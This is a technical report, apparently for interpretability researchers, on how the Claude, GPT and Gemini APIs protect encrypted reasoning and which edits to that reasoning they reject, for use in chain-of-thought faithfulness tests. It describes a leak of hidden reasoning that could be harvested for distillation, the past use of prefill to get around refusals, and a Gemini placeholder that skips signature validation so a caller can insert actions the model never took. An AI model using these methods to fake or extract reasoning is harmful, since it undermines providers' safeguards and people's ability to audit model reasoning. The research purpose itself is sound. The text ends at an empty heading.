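In May 2026, readable reasoning turned up by accident. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026), a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compared how well language models write programs together with computer-checked proofs that the programs are correct. The first experiment gave each model up to five attempts at each of 423 tasks, with reasoning off. Every reply was supposed to contain a list of code fragments in a fixed format. Yao's program extracted the list and ignored any prose around it, so a reply could include any amount of prose.

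On almost every call, Claude Opus 4.7 opened its visible reply with a tag marking the start of thinking, reasoned at length, closed the tag and then gave its answer. In the one example that Yao prints, from a task on adding large numbers, the tagged part is about 960 lines long and contains several abandoned proofs. It ends with a statement that the model is still stuck and will submit anyway.

Yao thinks this is a real chain of thought rather than a summary because it contains first-person hedging, false starts and self-corrections. He calls it a leak in the protections around hidden reasoning and suggests that others could collect such text to train their own models. He gives no count to support "almost every call". He also left Opus 4.7 out of the results because the comparison was meant for models that do not reason by default.

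Anthropic documents a milder form of the problem in a later model, Claude Opus 5, which can occasionally include internal tags in its visible output when thinking is disabled.

Yao measured visible deliberation in other models, and Opus 4.7 was an extreme case of it. Deliberation before the final list made up 56.6% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's output and 26.9% of Claude Haiku 4.5's. More than half of Sonnet's replies contained several versions of the list, each revising the one before. The GPT and Gemini models in the comparison wrote little or no visible deliberation.

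The tags and style make it plausible that Opus 4.7 was reasoning as it would with thinking on, but outsiders cannot check this because they cannot see the hidden trace. The thesis does show that answers can still contain reasoning when reasoning is turned off, so researchers who use that setting as a baseline need to check the replies for reasoning first.

The leaked text is ordinary output, so a caller can copy it and change a step. But Opus 4.7 does not accept a prefilled answer, so the caller cannot make the model continue from the changed step within the same reply.

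### Readable text was not editable text

The same limit applied to models that showed their reasoning openly. By default, the API for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking did not pass thoughts from one turn to the next, so a caller who edited them had no obvious way to send them back. One user in *Massive Regression* mentioned modifying Gemini's chain of thought to steer its responses, but did not explain how, or whether the model read the modified version. Google added thought signatures to the API around the time it introduced the summaries.

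Claude 3.7 Sonnet came closest to what an interventional test needs, since its thinking arrived in full as readable text and callers had to send it back when they used tools. But each block carried a signature to verify it, and Anthropic required callers to return the blocks unmodified. A researcher could find the 68 in a trace, but Anthropic provided no way to send back a 58 in its place as Claude's own reasoning. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, the signature in Claude 4 also holds the full thinking in encrypted form, which is probably why signatures became much longer with Claude 4.

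## Claude: signed thinking blocks and the end of prefill

Since launching Claude 4 on 22 May 2025, Anthropic has returned Claude's full reasoning in encrypted form, according to its *Claude Platform release notes*. The encrypted text is in each thinking block's signature field. When the caller sends a block back, the server uses this field to verify that Claude produced the block and to recover the reasoning.

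### One exchange with a tool

Suppose a user asks what 17 tickets at 24 euros each cost in dollars, and the caller gives Claude a tool that looks up exchange rates. Claude works out in its reasoning that the tickets cost 408 euros, then calls the tool. The response contains a thinking block followed by the tool call. On recent models, which leave out the readable text by default, a thinking block looks like this example from Anthropic:

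```json
{
  "type": "thinking",
  "thinking": "",
  "signature": "EosnCkYICxIMMb3LzNrMu..."
}
```

The exchange then continues as follows:

1. The caller's program looks up the rate, say 1.10 dollars to the euro.
2. It sends a second request with the user's question, Claude's message exactly as it arrived, and the rate.
3. The server verifies the signature and decrypts it.
4. The server puts the original reasoning back into the model's input.
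5. Claude continues the same response and answers $448.80.

In step 4 Claude gets its full reasoning back, even if the caller received only a summary or an empty field.

An interventional test would work well here, because Claude has to continue from reasoning it has already written. If a researcher could change "17 × 4 is 68" to "17 × 4 is 58" and the total to 398, an answer of $437.80 would show that Claude had used the altered step.

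### What happens when the caller changes a block

The table shows how the API treats each kind of change. A 400 error means the server rejects the request as invalid, so Claude writes nothing. The error messages come from Anthropic's *Troubleshooting thinking*.

| What the caller does | What happens |
|---|---|
| Edits the readable text of a thinking block in the latest assistant message | 400 error: the blocks "cannot be modified" |
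| Reorders the thinking blocks in that message or drops some of them | The same error |
| Alters, shortens or empties a signature | 400 error: "Invalid signature" |
| Writes text into the empty field of an omitted block | The request succeeds, but the server ignores the text |
| Leaves out all thinking from earlier turns, outside tool use | The request succeeds |
| Leaves out a thinking block between two that it keeps | Anthropic does not allow this |

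Writing into the empty field is the most misleading of these attempts, because the request still succeeds. A researcher could enter "17 × 4 is 58", get the correct answer of $448.80, and conclude that Claude had silently bypassed the error. But Claude would not have seen the edit, because the server rebuilds the reasoning from the signature.

Anthropic documents the "cannot be modified" error only for the latest assistant message. Editing a thinking summary in an earlier message should still not influence Claude, because the server does not give the summary to the model.

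Developers usually trigger this error by accident. Their program may rebuild Claude's message from its parts instead of returning it whole, or filter out a type of block it does not recognise. The rule also covers progress updates, which each have their own signature.

The "Invalid signature" message has two versions, which a researcher can tell apart by logging the full text. The shorter version mentions only the signature and means that the encrypted data itself failed to verify. The longer version adds that the block is bound to a different conversation, which means that something before the block has changed, though the signature may be intact. This second error comes from the prefix check, which Anthropic introduced to make distillation harder.

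Callers have more freedom to delete whole blocks than to edit them. In a conversation without tools where Claude reasoned in each of three turns, the caller may send back all three thinking blocks, none of them, or the second and third, but may not leave out only the second. A researcher can therefore compare Claude's next answer with and without its earlier reasoning.

Anthropic requires the caller to return Claude's thinking during a tool-use exchange, but how strictly the API enforces this depends on the thinking mode. In manual mode, the only one on Claude 4.5 and earlier models, the caller sets a target for the number of thinking tokens. The final assistant turn must begin with a thinking block in this mode, according to Anthropic's *Extended thinking*. Newer models use adaptive mode, in which Claude decides whether and how much to think, and the final assistant turn doesn't have to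 begin with a thinking block.

When a prefix check fails, Anthropic even recommends removing every thinking block from the history, leaving the other blocks in place and trying again. On models with that check, a researcher can apparently delete all the reasoning in the middle of a tool-use exchange. In the ticket example, Claude would still have the question and the exchange rate, but would have to work out the 408 euros again.

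The API may also adjust an inconsistent request without reporting an error. If the caller changes the thinking setting between a tool call and its result, the server runs that request with thinking off. It may also remove thinking blocks that would make a turn's structure invalid. Anthropic suggests checking the response for a thinking block to confirm that Claude was thinking. In adaptive mode, a missing block doesn't necessarily mean the server turned thinking off, because Claude also skips thinking on requests it judges simple.

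### Redacted thinking

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's thinking was readable except for passages that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, which were encrypted and returned in a separate type of block, `redacted_thinking`. According to AWS's *Thinking encryption*, the server decrypts such a block when the caller sends it back, so Claude can continue without losing the passage. AWS also publishes a test phrase that makes the model return a redacted block, so developers can check that their programs handle it.

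A redacted block has only a type and a field of encrypted data. An omitted block, by contrast, is an ordinary thinking block whose text the API has left out because of the display setting. A program that keeps only blocks of type `thinking` will silently drop the redacted ones, which is a common cause of the "cannot be modified" error.

AWS's guide says that Claude 4 models do not produce redacted blocks, but Anthropic's current guide still says that the API might return them. A program should therefore be ready to pass them back.

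Redaction could leave gaps in 3.7 Sonnet's readable thinking where the reasoning touched on something sensitive, even though Claude went on using the hidden passages. A researcher counting dangerous plans in the readable text would have missed any in those gaps. Anthropic retired the model from its API on 19 February 2026, so most outsiders can now examine such traces only in saved transcripts.

### Which earlier reasoning Claude still sees

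Even if the caller returns a genuine block unchanged, Claude may not see it. Models differ in how they treat reasoning from earlier turns:

| Models | Reasoning from earlier turns |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 and later, Sonnet 4.6 and later, Haiku 5.5, all Fable and Mythos models | Stays in the model's input |
| Earlier Opus and Sonnet models, Haiku 4.5 and earlier | The API removes it once the user sends a new message other than a tool result |

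The API removes these blocks without returning an error. Suppose a user asks Sonnet 4.5 for 17 × 24 and then asks, in a new message, how it got the answer. Sonnet's context will include its first reply but not the reasoning behind it, so its explanation is a reconstruction. Opus 4.5 would still have the original reasoning in its context, so a researcher who asked both models this question would be testing different things.

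The same problem affects early answering. Lanham and colleagues put the final question in a new user message. If a researcher did the same with thinking blocks on Sonnet 4.5, the API would delete the reasoning before the question reached the model. The reasoning would then appear to have no influence, however much the model normally depends on it.

Callers can override the default in either direction with a context-editing option that Anthropic added on 28 October 2025. Researchers can therefore test the effect of earlier reasoning by running the same conversation with and without it. The option keeps or clears the thinking of whole turns, so this test cannot show which step mattered.

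Anthropic charges input tokens only for thinking blocks that reach the model, so researchers can use billing to check whether a block got through. They can send the conversation with and without the block and compare the total input tokens, including any read from the cache. If the totals are the same, the block did not reach the model and cannot have affected the answer. Changing the model or the account during a conversation can also make the API drop blocks.

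### The end of prefilled answers

Anthropic used to recommend prefilling the visible answer. In 2025, its *Prefill Claude’s response* told developers that a few prefilled sentences could greatly improve Claude's performance in some cases. It suggested using them to skip introductions, enforce a format such as JSON or keep Claude in character in a role-play.

Even then, prefilling did not work with thinking on. This ruled out a particularly useful test, in which a researcher would keep a genuine thinking block and add the first words of the answer, so that Claude had to answer immediately from that reasoning.

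Anthropic withdrew prefilling one model at a time. Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026, was the first model without it, and Sonnet 4.6 followed on 17 February. Mythos Preview and all later models also reject prefilling, whether thinking is on or off. Haiku models kept it longest because Haiku 4.5 had no successor until 7 October. A request that ends with a partial assistant message now gets a 400 error, which Anthropic's *Errors* lists as "Prefilling assistant messages is not supported for this model."

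The change also affected ordinary software. In *Bug*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user of the coding tool Antigravity reported that long tasks failed on two Claude models. Sonnet 4.6 returned an error that the conversation must end with a user message, and Opus 4.6 returned one that the final block in an assistant message cannot be thinking. The user suspected that Antigravity had added an incomplete assistant message to the history.

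The error from Opus 4.6 also stops researchers from ending a request with a genuine thinking block and having Claude write only the answer. Repeating such a request would show how answers vary when the reasoning stays fixed.

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* explains that prefill was removed because Claude is now capable enough, and follows instructions well enough, that most tasks that used prefill no longer need it. It does not mention misuse as a motive, although it lists getting around unnecessary refusals among prefill's former uses.

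Removing prefill still had a safety benefit. The Opus 4.6 system card describes prefilling an unfinished message as more powerful than inserting finished ones. Anthropic's automated auditor, a model that tests other models for bad behaviour, can still do both. Public users cannot prefill an unfinished message, so Anthropic tells the model that scores the audits not to treat behaviour after such a prefill as an opportunity for real-world misuse. Anthropic kept this ability for the auditor because it adds "some modest additional value" in getting a model to describe itself.

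Callers can still insert finished messages, and Anthropic found Opus 4.6 slightly more resistant than Opus 4.5 to attacks that use them.

### What researchers lost

When prefill ended, researchers mainly lost the ability to edit a chain of thought in the visible answer and have Claude continue from it. On Claude 4.5 and earlier, they could turn thinking off, ask Claude to show its working and run the 68-to-58 test on the visible reply. This was in effect the added-mistakes test of Lanham and colleagues, but it could not show how Claude uses its hidden trace.

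Anthropic's suggested replacement for prefill does not preserve the 17 × 24 test. Anthropic recommends quoting the end of a partial response in a user message and asking Claude to carry on, which is reasonable for an interrupted essay. In the test, however, Claude would no longer be continuing its own reply and could start the calculation again. It might also treat the quoted working as the user's claim and correct it more readily than its own.

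Researchers also used prefill to force an immediate answer in a fixed format. Anthropic now recommends structured outputs, which restrict a response to a format the caller defines, or a tool that accepts only certain labels. Either can return just a letter from A to E, but neither by itself stops Claude from thinking before it answers. The answer may therefore depend on new reasoning as well as the reasoning the researcher meant to test.

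Prefilling had weaknesses as a research method even on the last models that accepted it. Wang and colleagues tested whether models could tell that someone had inserted or edited their earlier messages. They used two-option questions on which the model consistently preferred one answer. When asked about possible tampering, Opus 4.5 detected 9–35% of prefills that opposed its preference, depending on the setup, and never flagged an untouched message. Models also often moved back towards their usual answer without saying that anything was wrong.

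Wang and colleagues found that a mismatch in style mainly affected whether a model called the text foreign, while a conflict with its preferences mainly affected whether it went back to its usual answer. Even a close copy of Claude's style would therefore not be enough to make it accept the content. The open models that Napa and colleagues tested were close to chance at detecting edits, but those edits were to reasoning, so the results do not show that Opus 4.5 detects edits better. The detection rates for preferences also may not apply to a wrong digit in a sum.

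A shrinking set of models still allows prefilling. Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 accept it, as does Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic scheduled to retire on 30 November 2026. Researchers can also ask for access to several retired models, including Claude 3 Opus, 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.1, through Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program. These predate the end of prefill, so they should still accept a prefilled answer. But tests on them are weak evidence about current models, because Lanham and colleagues found that reliance on written reasoning varies with model size and task difficulty.

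### Forced tool calls

Callers can also fix the start of Claude's output by forcing a tool call. Claude normally decides whether to use a tool, but callers can use the `tool_choice` setting to require a call to a specific tool or to any tool Claude chooses. Where the API accepts a forced call, the response starts with that call and contains no thinking block.

A researcher could define a tool called `submit_answer` that takes one letter from A to E and force Claude to call it, so that Claude has to choose without any new thinking. If Claude had already reasoned earlier in the conversation, and the model keeps earlier thinking, the choice would show which answer Claude gives based on that reasoning. This resembles early answering, except that the researcher can stop the reasoning only where Claude's previous response ended. It also gives less control than a prefill, because the researcher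 can choose the tool and its permitted inputs but cannot write the beginning of a sentence for Claude to continue.

Anthropic has removed forced tool calls from most of its newest models. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 were the first without them, on 1 September 2026, followed by Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September. Haiku 5.5 was released later but still accepts them.

| Models | Prefilled answer | Forced tool call |
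|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 and earlier | Only with thinking off | Only with thinking off |
| Mythos Preview, Claude 4.6 to 4.8, Opus 5, Sonnet 5, Fable 5, Mythos 5, Haiku 5.5 | Rejected | Accepted, except in manual thinking mode |
| Fable and Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 | Rejected | Rejected |

The release notes give no reason for the removal. They direct developers to structured outputs or to strict tool use, which guarantees that a tool's input has the right format. With strict tool use, Claude still decides whether to call the tool and can think first. Developers who need well-formed data lose little, but researchers can no longer use a forced call to make these models answer without further thinking.

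## OpenAI: encrypted reasoning items

OpenAI's Responses API, which OpenAI recommends for reasoning models, can carry reasoning from one request to the next. OpenAI can either keep the reasoning on its servers or give the caller an encrypted copy to send back. In both cases, the API returns a list of items, which can include messages, tool calls and reasoning items. A reasoning item represents some of the model's hidden reasoning.

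### Stored and stateless reasoning

The server stores responses by default and, according to OpenAI, keeps each one for 30 days. To continue the conversation, the caller sends only the new message and the earlier response's ID, in the `previous_response_id` field. OpenAI still charges for all the earlier input tokens in the chain of responses. A caller can also attach responses to a conversation object, whose items have no 30-day limit.

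A researcher who uses stored responses has only an ID, so there is no reasoning text to edit, even in encrypted form.

The caller can turn storage off by setting `store` to false, and it is always off for organisations with Zero Data Retention, an arrangement under which OpenAI does not keep their data. Each reasoning item then has an `encrypted_content` field, which the caller sends back with the rest of the history. Callers once had to request this field, but the API now includes it by default. A developer who tried to get it for a stored response received an error that encrypted content "cannot be requested for persisted responses", quoted in the forum thread *Unable to fetch encrypted content with stored responses*.

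### One exchange without storage

Suppose a user again asks what 17 tickets at 24 euros each cost in dollars, this time of a GPT model. The caller's first request looks like this, with the description of the exchange-rate tool left out:

```json
{
  "model": "gpt-6.2-astra",
  "store": false,
  "input": "What do 17 tickets at 24 euros each cost in dollars?",
  "tools": [ ... ]
}
```

The model works out 408 euros in its hidden reasoning and calls the tool. The response's output then contains two items:

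```json
[
  {
    "type": "reasoning",
    "id": "rs_01",
    "summary": [],
    "encrypted_content": "gAAAAABpF..."
  },
  {
    "type": "function_call",
    "call_id": "call_01",
    "name": "get_exchange_rate",
    "arguments": "{\"from\": \"EUR\", \"to\": \"USD\"}"
  }
]
```

The caller's program looks up the rate, 1.10. Its second request contains the original question, both items in their original order, and a new item with the rate and the same `call_id`. The server decrypts the reasoning, and the model continues from 408 euros and converts it to $448.80.

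Chat Completions, OpenAI's older interface, works with messages instead of items. The caller resends the visible conversation each time, and OpenAI describes passing reasoning back only for the Responses API. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* says that GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra cannot call tools through Chat Completions, and that GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can call them only with reasoning off. The two GPT-6.2 models cannot call tools through it either. So no GPT-6 model in these guides can reason, call a tool and then resume its reasoning through Chat Completions.

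### The fields of a reasoning item

A forum user copied the format of a reasoning item into the thread *How to use reasoning.encrypted_content with store=False (stateless)*. Apart from its type, an item has these fields:

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| `id` | An identifier that begins with "rs_" |
| `summary` | A list of readable summaries, which may be empty |
| `encrypted_content` | The encrypted reasoning |
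| `content` | Reasoning in plain text |
| `status` | Whether the item is in progress, completed or incomplete |

For closed models, OpenAI's reasoning guide describes sending back only the encrypted form of the reasoning. Someone might try to insert a false step in the `content` field, but the forum user labels that field as the readable reasoning of gpt-oss, OpenAI's family of open-weight models. A successful request would not show that the model had read text placed there. The same is true of the empty text field in Claude's thinking blocks.

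Editing a summary probably does not affect the model, although the guide does not state this explicitly. The API leaves summaries out unless the caller asks for them, and the model can continue its reasoning without one. In *Does the responses API need reasoning summary from previous calls?*, a forum user answers that the model sees the encrypted reasoning, not the summary, and that removing the summary saves no tokens. The user who copied the item format also expected the API to accept invented summaries and IDs, but had not tested this and noted that the ID might be a check value computed from the item's contents.

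A researcher could test whether the model sees either field by putting an invented password in it. If the model cannot repeat a password that appears only in the summary, it probably did not see the summary. An incorrect sum would be a poor test, because a model that read it might correct it and give the same answer as one that never saw it.

### Altered and missing items

The reasoning guide does not say what happens if a caller changes `encrypted_content`. When Green tried this in May 2026, any change produced an error.

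Leaving out a whole reasoning item can also cause an error. Developers using o4-mini and GPT-5.3-Codex have reported 400 errors after sending back a reasoning item without the message or tool call that followed it, or a message without its reasoning item. In at least some of these cases, the program had removed the reasoning but kept the IDs of the items linked to it.

Starting with GPT-6.2, the API drops a reasoning item if the caller has edited the part of the conversation that precedes it, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*. The request still runs, but answer quality may decline and the model may use extra tokens repeating earlier work. The response lists the dropped items in `input_transformations` and gives `prefix_mismatch` as the reason if the history was edited. The API can also drop items when the model, organisation or end user changes.

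This rules out an experiment in which a researcher keeps the reasoning about 17 tickets but changes the question to 16, to see which one the model follows. An answer of $422.40, the price of 16 tickets, wouldn't show that GPT-6.2 follows the question over its own reasoning, because the API would have removed the reasoning and left only the question. Researchers should record `input_transformations` for every run and exclude runs in which the API removed reasoning they meant to test.

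Some changes to the conversation remain possible:

- **The tool's output.** It comes after the reasoning that led to the call, so the researcher can supply a rate of 1.20 instead of 1.10. Changing the rate later would remove any reasoning that came after it.
- **Whole items.** Deleting an item without editing the others does not by itself count as an edited history. A researcher may therefore be able to remove an earlier tool result and keep the reasoning based on it, if the request does not run into the pairing errors above.
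- **Top-level instructions.** GPT-6.2 places the text of the request's `instructions` field after the conversation. Changing that field should therefore leave the earlier reasoning in place, whereas editing a developer message at the start of the conversation would remove it.

### Reasoning from earlier turns

Even a valid item in an unchanged conversation may not reach the model, because models released before GPT-5.6 by default use reasoning only from the current turn. GPT-5.6 (dated 9 July in OpenAI's *Changelog*, 2026) added persisted reasoning, which keeps reasoning from earlier turns in the model's input.

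This is easy to miss. In the forum example *How to use reasoning.encrypted_content with store=False (stateless)*, a developer asks o4-mini why the sky is blue, then sends back its entire output and asks for a one-sentence summary. The program returns the encrypted reasoning correctly, but under the current default, o4-mini would write the summary without seeing that reasoning.

On models that support persisted reasoning, the caller can set `reasoning.context` to `all_turns` or `current_turn`. This allows the same whole-turn comparison as Anthropic's context-editing option. It also works with stored responses, so it is one of the few tests of the reasoning that a researcher can run with only a response ID.

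The response shows which of the two modes the model used. This is worth checking because the default varies between models, and `all_turns` cannot restore reasoning that is missing from the request.

### Past assistant messages and prefill

OpenAI's reasoning guide and its guides to GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 describe no way for a caller to write the start of the model's current message or reasoning and have the model continue it. The old Completions endpoint did continue text the caller supplied, but it served models that predate hidden reasoning.

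Callers can, however, write past assistant messages. *WebSocket events*, in OpenAI's API reference, says that assistant messages in the input are "presumed to have been generated by the model in previous interactions". A caller could therefore add a finished reply containing "17 × 4 is 58", though this would not be a prefill.

A label called `phase` makes the distinction less obvious. Callers can use it to mark an assistant message as a final answer or as commentary, OpenAI's term for the progress updates a model writes while still working. Marking the false sum as commentary would make it look like part of unfinished work, but it would still be a complete, visible message, and the model would begin a new one after it. The `status` field can describe a message as incomplete, but OpenAI says it fills in this field when the API returns items, and does not present it as a way to request a continuation.

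Anthropic's newer models reject a request that ends with an assistant message. OpenAI's guides don't mention such an error, so the request might succeed on a GPT model. A researcher who tries it with a half-finished sentence should check whether the output continues from where the sentence stops. Even if it does, the continuation may not be immediate, because callers can't turn reasoning off on GPT-6.2 and the model may reason before it continues.

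Since 3 September 2026, callers have been able to interrupt a GPT-6 model while it works by sending another user message over an open connection, a feature called mid-turn steering. According to OpenAI's *Responses*, the current response may stop at a safe point, and a new response then continues from it with the added message. A researcher could send "17 × 4 is 58" this way, but the model would receive it as a claim by the user, and the researcher could not insert it at a chosen sentence of the hidden reasoning.

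### Compaction items

Experimenters can also lose access to parts of the visible history in long conversations. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*, the company introduced compaction with that model. Compaction replaces older context with a shorter encrypted item, which OpenAI says carries forward "key prior state and reasoning" and is not meant for people to interpret.

The caller can start compaction in three ways:

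- set a token limit, such as 200,000, above which the server compacts the conversation automatically
- end a request with an item of type `compaction_trigger`
- send the conversation to a separate endpoint, `/responses/compact`, and use the shortened version that it returns in the next request

OpenAI's sample output from the separate endpoint contains the user's request for a web page about a dog-petting café in readable text, followed by an encrypted compaction item. After automatic compaction, the caller can drop everything before the newest compaction item. Automatic compaction also puts the descriptions of any tools the developer added during the conversation into the encrypted item.

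Compaction hides more from a researcher than a reasoning item does. Suppose the model has told the user that the tickets cost 408 euros. Before compaction, the researcher can read that reply and delete it to see whether a later answer depends on it. Afterwards, the figure may survive only inside the encrypted item. The researcher can't tell whether it is there, whether it came from the reply or the hidden reasoning, or whether the model changed it while shortening the conversation.

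The researcher can still ask the same question with the full history and with the compacted one, and compare the answers. But compaction also removes visible messages, so the comparison would not measure the effect of the reasoning alone.

Compaction is optional in the Responses API, so researchers can avoid the problem by leaving it off and keeping conversations within the model's context limit. OpenAI's newer Agents API, which manages long-running sessions for the caller, handles compaction itself and has run it in the background by default since 30 October 2026. Systems with several agents can hide more context, because the Responses API also allows encrypted messages between agents.

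## Gemini: thought signatures and inserted function calls

Google returns Gemini's encrypted reasoning as a thought signature, a string attached to one of the visible parts of a response. A part is a unit of content, such as text or a function call (Google's term for a tool call). Google's *Thought signatures* says callers should send each signature back exactly as they received it, in the same part. The Google Cloud edition calls the signature a "save state", from which Gemini resumes its reasoning after a function call.

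### Where the signature sits

On Gemini 3 models, the position depends on what the response contains:

- **One function call.** The signature is on that call.
- **Several parallel calls.** Only the first call has a signature.
- **No function call.** The signature is on the last part of the response, if the model did any thinking.

If the caller streams a text response, the signature may arrive in a part with empty text. A program that discards empty parts will lose the reasoning without getting an error. Callers also shouldn't merge a part that has a signature with one that doesn't, because the signature's position shows where the reasoning belongs.

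These rules apply to GenerateContent, where the caller sends the whole history with each request. The newer Interactions API returns reasoning in separate thought steps, each with a mandatory signature and an optional summary. The caller can also leave the history on Google's servers and refer to it by an ID, which leaves no reasoning block to edit, as with OpenAI's stored responses.

### One turn with two function calls

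In Google's example, a user asks Gemini to check flight AA100 and, if it is delayed, book a taxi for two hours before departure. This takes three requests:

| Request | What the caller sends | What Gemini returns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user's message and descriptions of the two functions | A call to `check_flight`, with signature A |
| 2 | The user's message, the first call with signature A, and its result: delayed, leaving at 12 PM | A call to `book_taxi` for 10 AM, with signature B |
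| 3 | Everything in request 2, the second call with signature B, and its result: success | A text answer |

All three requests belong to one turn. Each function call in the turn, together with its result, is what Google calls a step. Request 3 must still include signature A, although the caller already sent it in request 2.

### What the API checks

Google first made returning signatures mandatory with Gemini 3. The API treats the latest user message with ordinary content, such as text, as the start of the current turn. Function results don't count, although the caller sends them in the user role. In every step after that message, the first function call must have its signature. If one is missing, the API returns a 400 error that identifies the call and its position in the history. The rule applies even at the `minimal` thinking level, but the API does not enforce it for Gemini 3 Pro Image.

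Google does not validate function calls from earlier turns. Callers can also leave signatures off ordinary text, though the answers may be worse.

Once the user sends a new message, the API therefore no longer checks any earlier calls. If the user then asks what time the taxi will come, the caller could drop both signatures, or add a second taxi booking that Gemini never made, and the API would still accept the request under the Gemini 3 rule.

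The API probably rejects a made-up signature within the current turn. In the forum thread *Gemini 3 "Thought signature is not valid"*, a developer reports that error, which suggests that the API checks more than whether the field is filled.

It is less clear whether the API checks that a signature matches its call. If it does not, a researcher could keep signature B, change the taxi time from 10 AM to 8 AM, and see whether Gemini follows its hidden reasoning or the visible record. Google tells callers to return the call unchanged but does not describe what happens if they don't. In another of its examples, on the weather in Paris and London, the model's call has an argument named `location`, but the caller returns it as `city` with the same signature. This looks like a documentation error, so it is weak evidence that the API would accept such a change.

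### Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 4

The rules were looser for Gemini 2.5, and the guidance for Gemini 4 asks callers to keep more:

| | Gemini 2.5 | Gemini 3 | Gemini 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature in a response with function calls | On the first part, whatever its type | On the first function call | On the first function call |
| Signature in a response without function calls | None | On the last part, if the model did any thinking | On the final text |
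| Returning signatures on function calls in the current turn | Optional | Required | Required |
| Returning signatures from earlier turns | Optional | Recommended, not validated | Google says to keep them all |

Gemini 2.5 is the easiest of the three for testing what happens when the reasoning behind a function call is missing, because the caller can leave that reasoning out. However, since 18 September 2026, Google has allowed only people who were already using the Gemini 2.5 models to access them.

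The first Gemini 4 model in the Gemini API, Argon, came out on 13 October 2026. In its migration guide, Google tells developers to preserve signatures from all previous turns, on both function calls and final text. According to the guide, Gemini 3 Pro and later models return an error if an expected signature is missing. The guide does not specify whether Gemini 4 returns this error when a signature from an earlier turn is missing, or only performs worse without it. A researcher can find out by sending the same two-turn conversation with and without the first turn's signature.

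The advice to keep old signatures fits a change in Gemini 3.5 Flash and later models, which by default carry forward reasoning from earlier turns if it is in the history. Where the API doesn't validate earlier turns, a researcher can therefore remove old signatures and measure how the next answer changes, much like the whole-turn comparisons that Anthropic and OpenAI allow. The Gemini 3 rule does not appear to prevent the caller from removing only one middle turn's signature, which Anthropic forbids. On models older than 3.5 Flash, an unchanged answer would mean little, because the model may not have used the earlier reasoning.

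### The placeholder for inserted calls

Callers sometimes have a legitimate reason to include a function call that Gemini didn't make. An application might always look up the user's location before Gemini starts, or a developer might move a half-finished task to Gemini from a model that has no thought signatures. For such cases, Google documents that callers can skip validation by replacing the signature with either of two placeholders: `skip_thought_signature_validator` or `context_engineering_is_the_way_to_go`.

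In the taxi example, an inserted call could look like this:

```json
{
  "functionCall": {
    "id": "call_02",
    "name": "book_taxi",
    "args": { "time": "8 AM" }
  },
  "thoughtSignature": "skip_thought_signature_validator"
}
```

Google strongly discourages inserting function calls. The Google Cloud edition of the documentation, which lists only the first placeholder, describes it as a last resort that will hurt the model's performance.

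The placeholder string lets a caller give Gemini a false record of its own actions, or a true record of another model's, but not write Gemini's thoughts. The string contains no reasoning, and the caller cannot produce a valid signature containing a thought such as "17 × 4 is 58". Gemini receives a record that a taxi was booked for 8 AM, for example, but no hidden reasoning that explains why.

Moving a task from another model to Gemini also transfers less than the handover experiment by von Recum and colleagues did, because Gemini receives only the other model's actions, their results and any visible text.

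The exemption may not work through an intermediary. The developer in the forum thread, who used Gemini 3 through OpenRouter, could not find a signature in the response, and sending `skip_thought_signature_validator` did not help. It is unclear from the post whether OpenRouter passed the placeholder on, so researchers would do better to call Google's API directly. They should also check what their own software sends, because at least one code library adds the placeholder automatically when a signature is missing, and an experiment could then lose the model's reasoning without any error.

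Google documents the placeholder for Gemini 3. The Gemini 4 migration guide does not mention it, so researchers should first test it on that model with a harmless call.

### Testing Gemini with an action it did not take

With the placeholder, researchers can alter what Gemini appears to have done and have it continue within the same turn. In the taxi example, the flight leaves at 12 PM, so the taxi should come at 10 AM. The researcher keeps the genuine flight check with signature A, adds the false booking for 8 AM, and supplies a result saying that it succeeded. Gemini might then respond in one of three ways:

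- It continues, telling the user that the taxi is booked for 8 AM.
- It corrects the mistake by booking another taxi for 10 AM or pointing out that the time is wrong.
- It disowns the action by saying that it did not make this booking.

This is like changing 68 to 58 in the 17 × 24 test, except that the error is in an action instead of a line of reasoning. This test can show whether Gemini checks its earlier actions against the user's request. If Gemini repeats the wrong time, the researcher still can't tell whether it missed the error or noticed it and didn't mention it.

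A fair comparison needs at least three versions of the history:

| Version | Taxi booking | Signature on the booking |
|---|---|---|
| A | Gemini's own, for 10 AM | Genuine |
| B | Gemini's own, for 10 AM | Placeholder |
| C | False, for 8 AM | Placeholder |

Version C has a different time from version A and also lacks the reasoning behind the booking, so comparing them would mix two effects. Comparing B with C isolates the effect of the false time. Comparing A with B shows the effect of the missing reasoning, if the API accepts a placeholder on a genuine call. That comparison could understate how much Gemini relies on its reasoning, because all three versions keep signature A from the flight check, when Gemini may already have planned the booking.

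The false call may also have little effect if Gemini would never make it, like the hand-written sentences that Macar and colleagues inserted. A researcher could instead run the original request many times and collect cases in which Gemini itself picks a wrong time. These calls would come with genuine signatures, so the researcher could test each one with and without its reasoning. If a capable model makes such a simple mistake too rarely, the task would need to be harder.

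If Gemini returns to its own choice without comment, as models often did in the tests by Wang and colleagues, the second and third outcomes will be hard to tell apart. A new booking for 10 AM corrects the mistake but doesn't show whether Gemini treated the first booking as its own. The researcher could ask afterwards who made the first booking, but the question itself might make Gemini suspicious.

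Formatting errors can also look like a reaction to the false action. Google requires exactly one result for each function call, with the same name and ID as the call. If the calls and results don't match, the API does not yet return an error, but Gemini usually gives an empty response, which a researcher who wrote both by hand could mistake for a refusal to continue. With parallel calls, all the calls must come before all the results, or the API returns a 400 error.

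Researchers can change what a function returns without using the placeholder. In request 2, for example, the caller can report that the flight is on time and see whether Gemini still books a taxi. This tests how Gemini responds to new information without giving it a false account of its own behaviour.

### Prefilled answers

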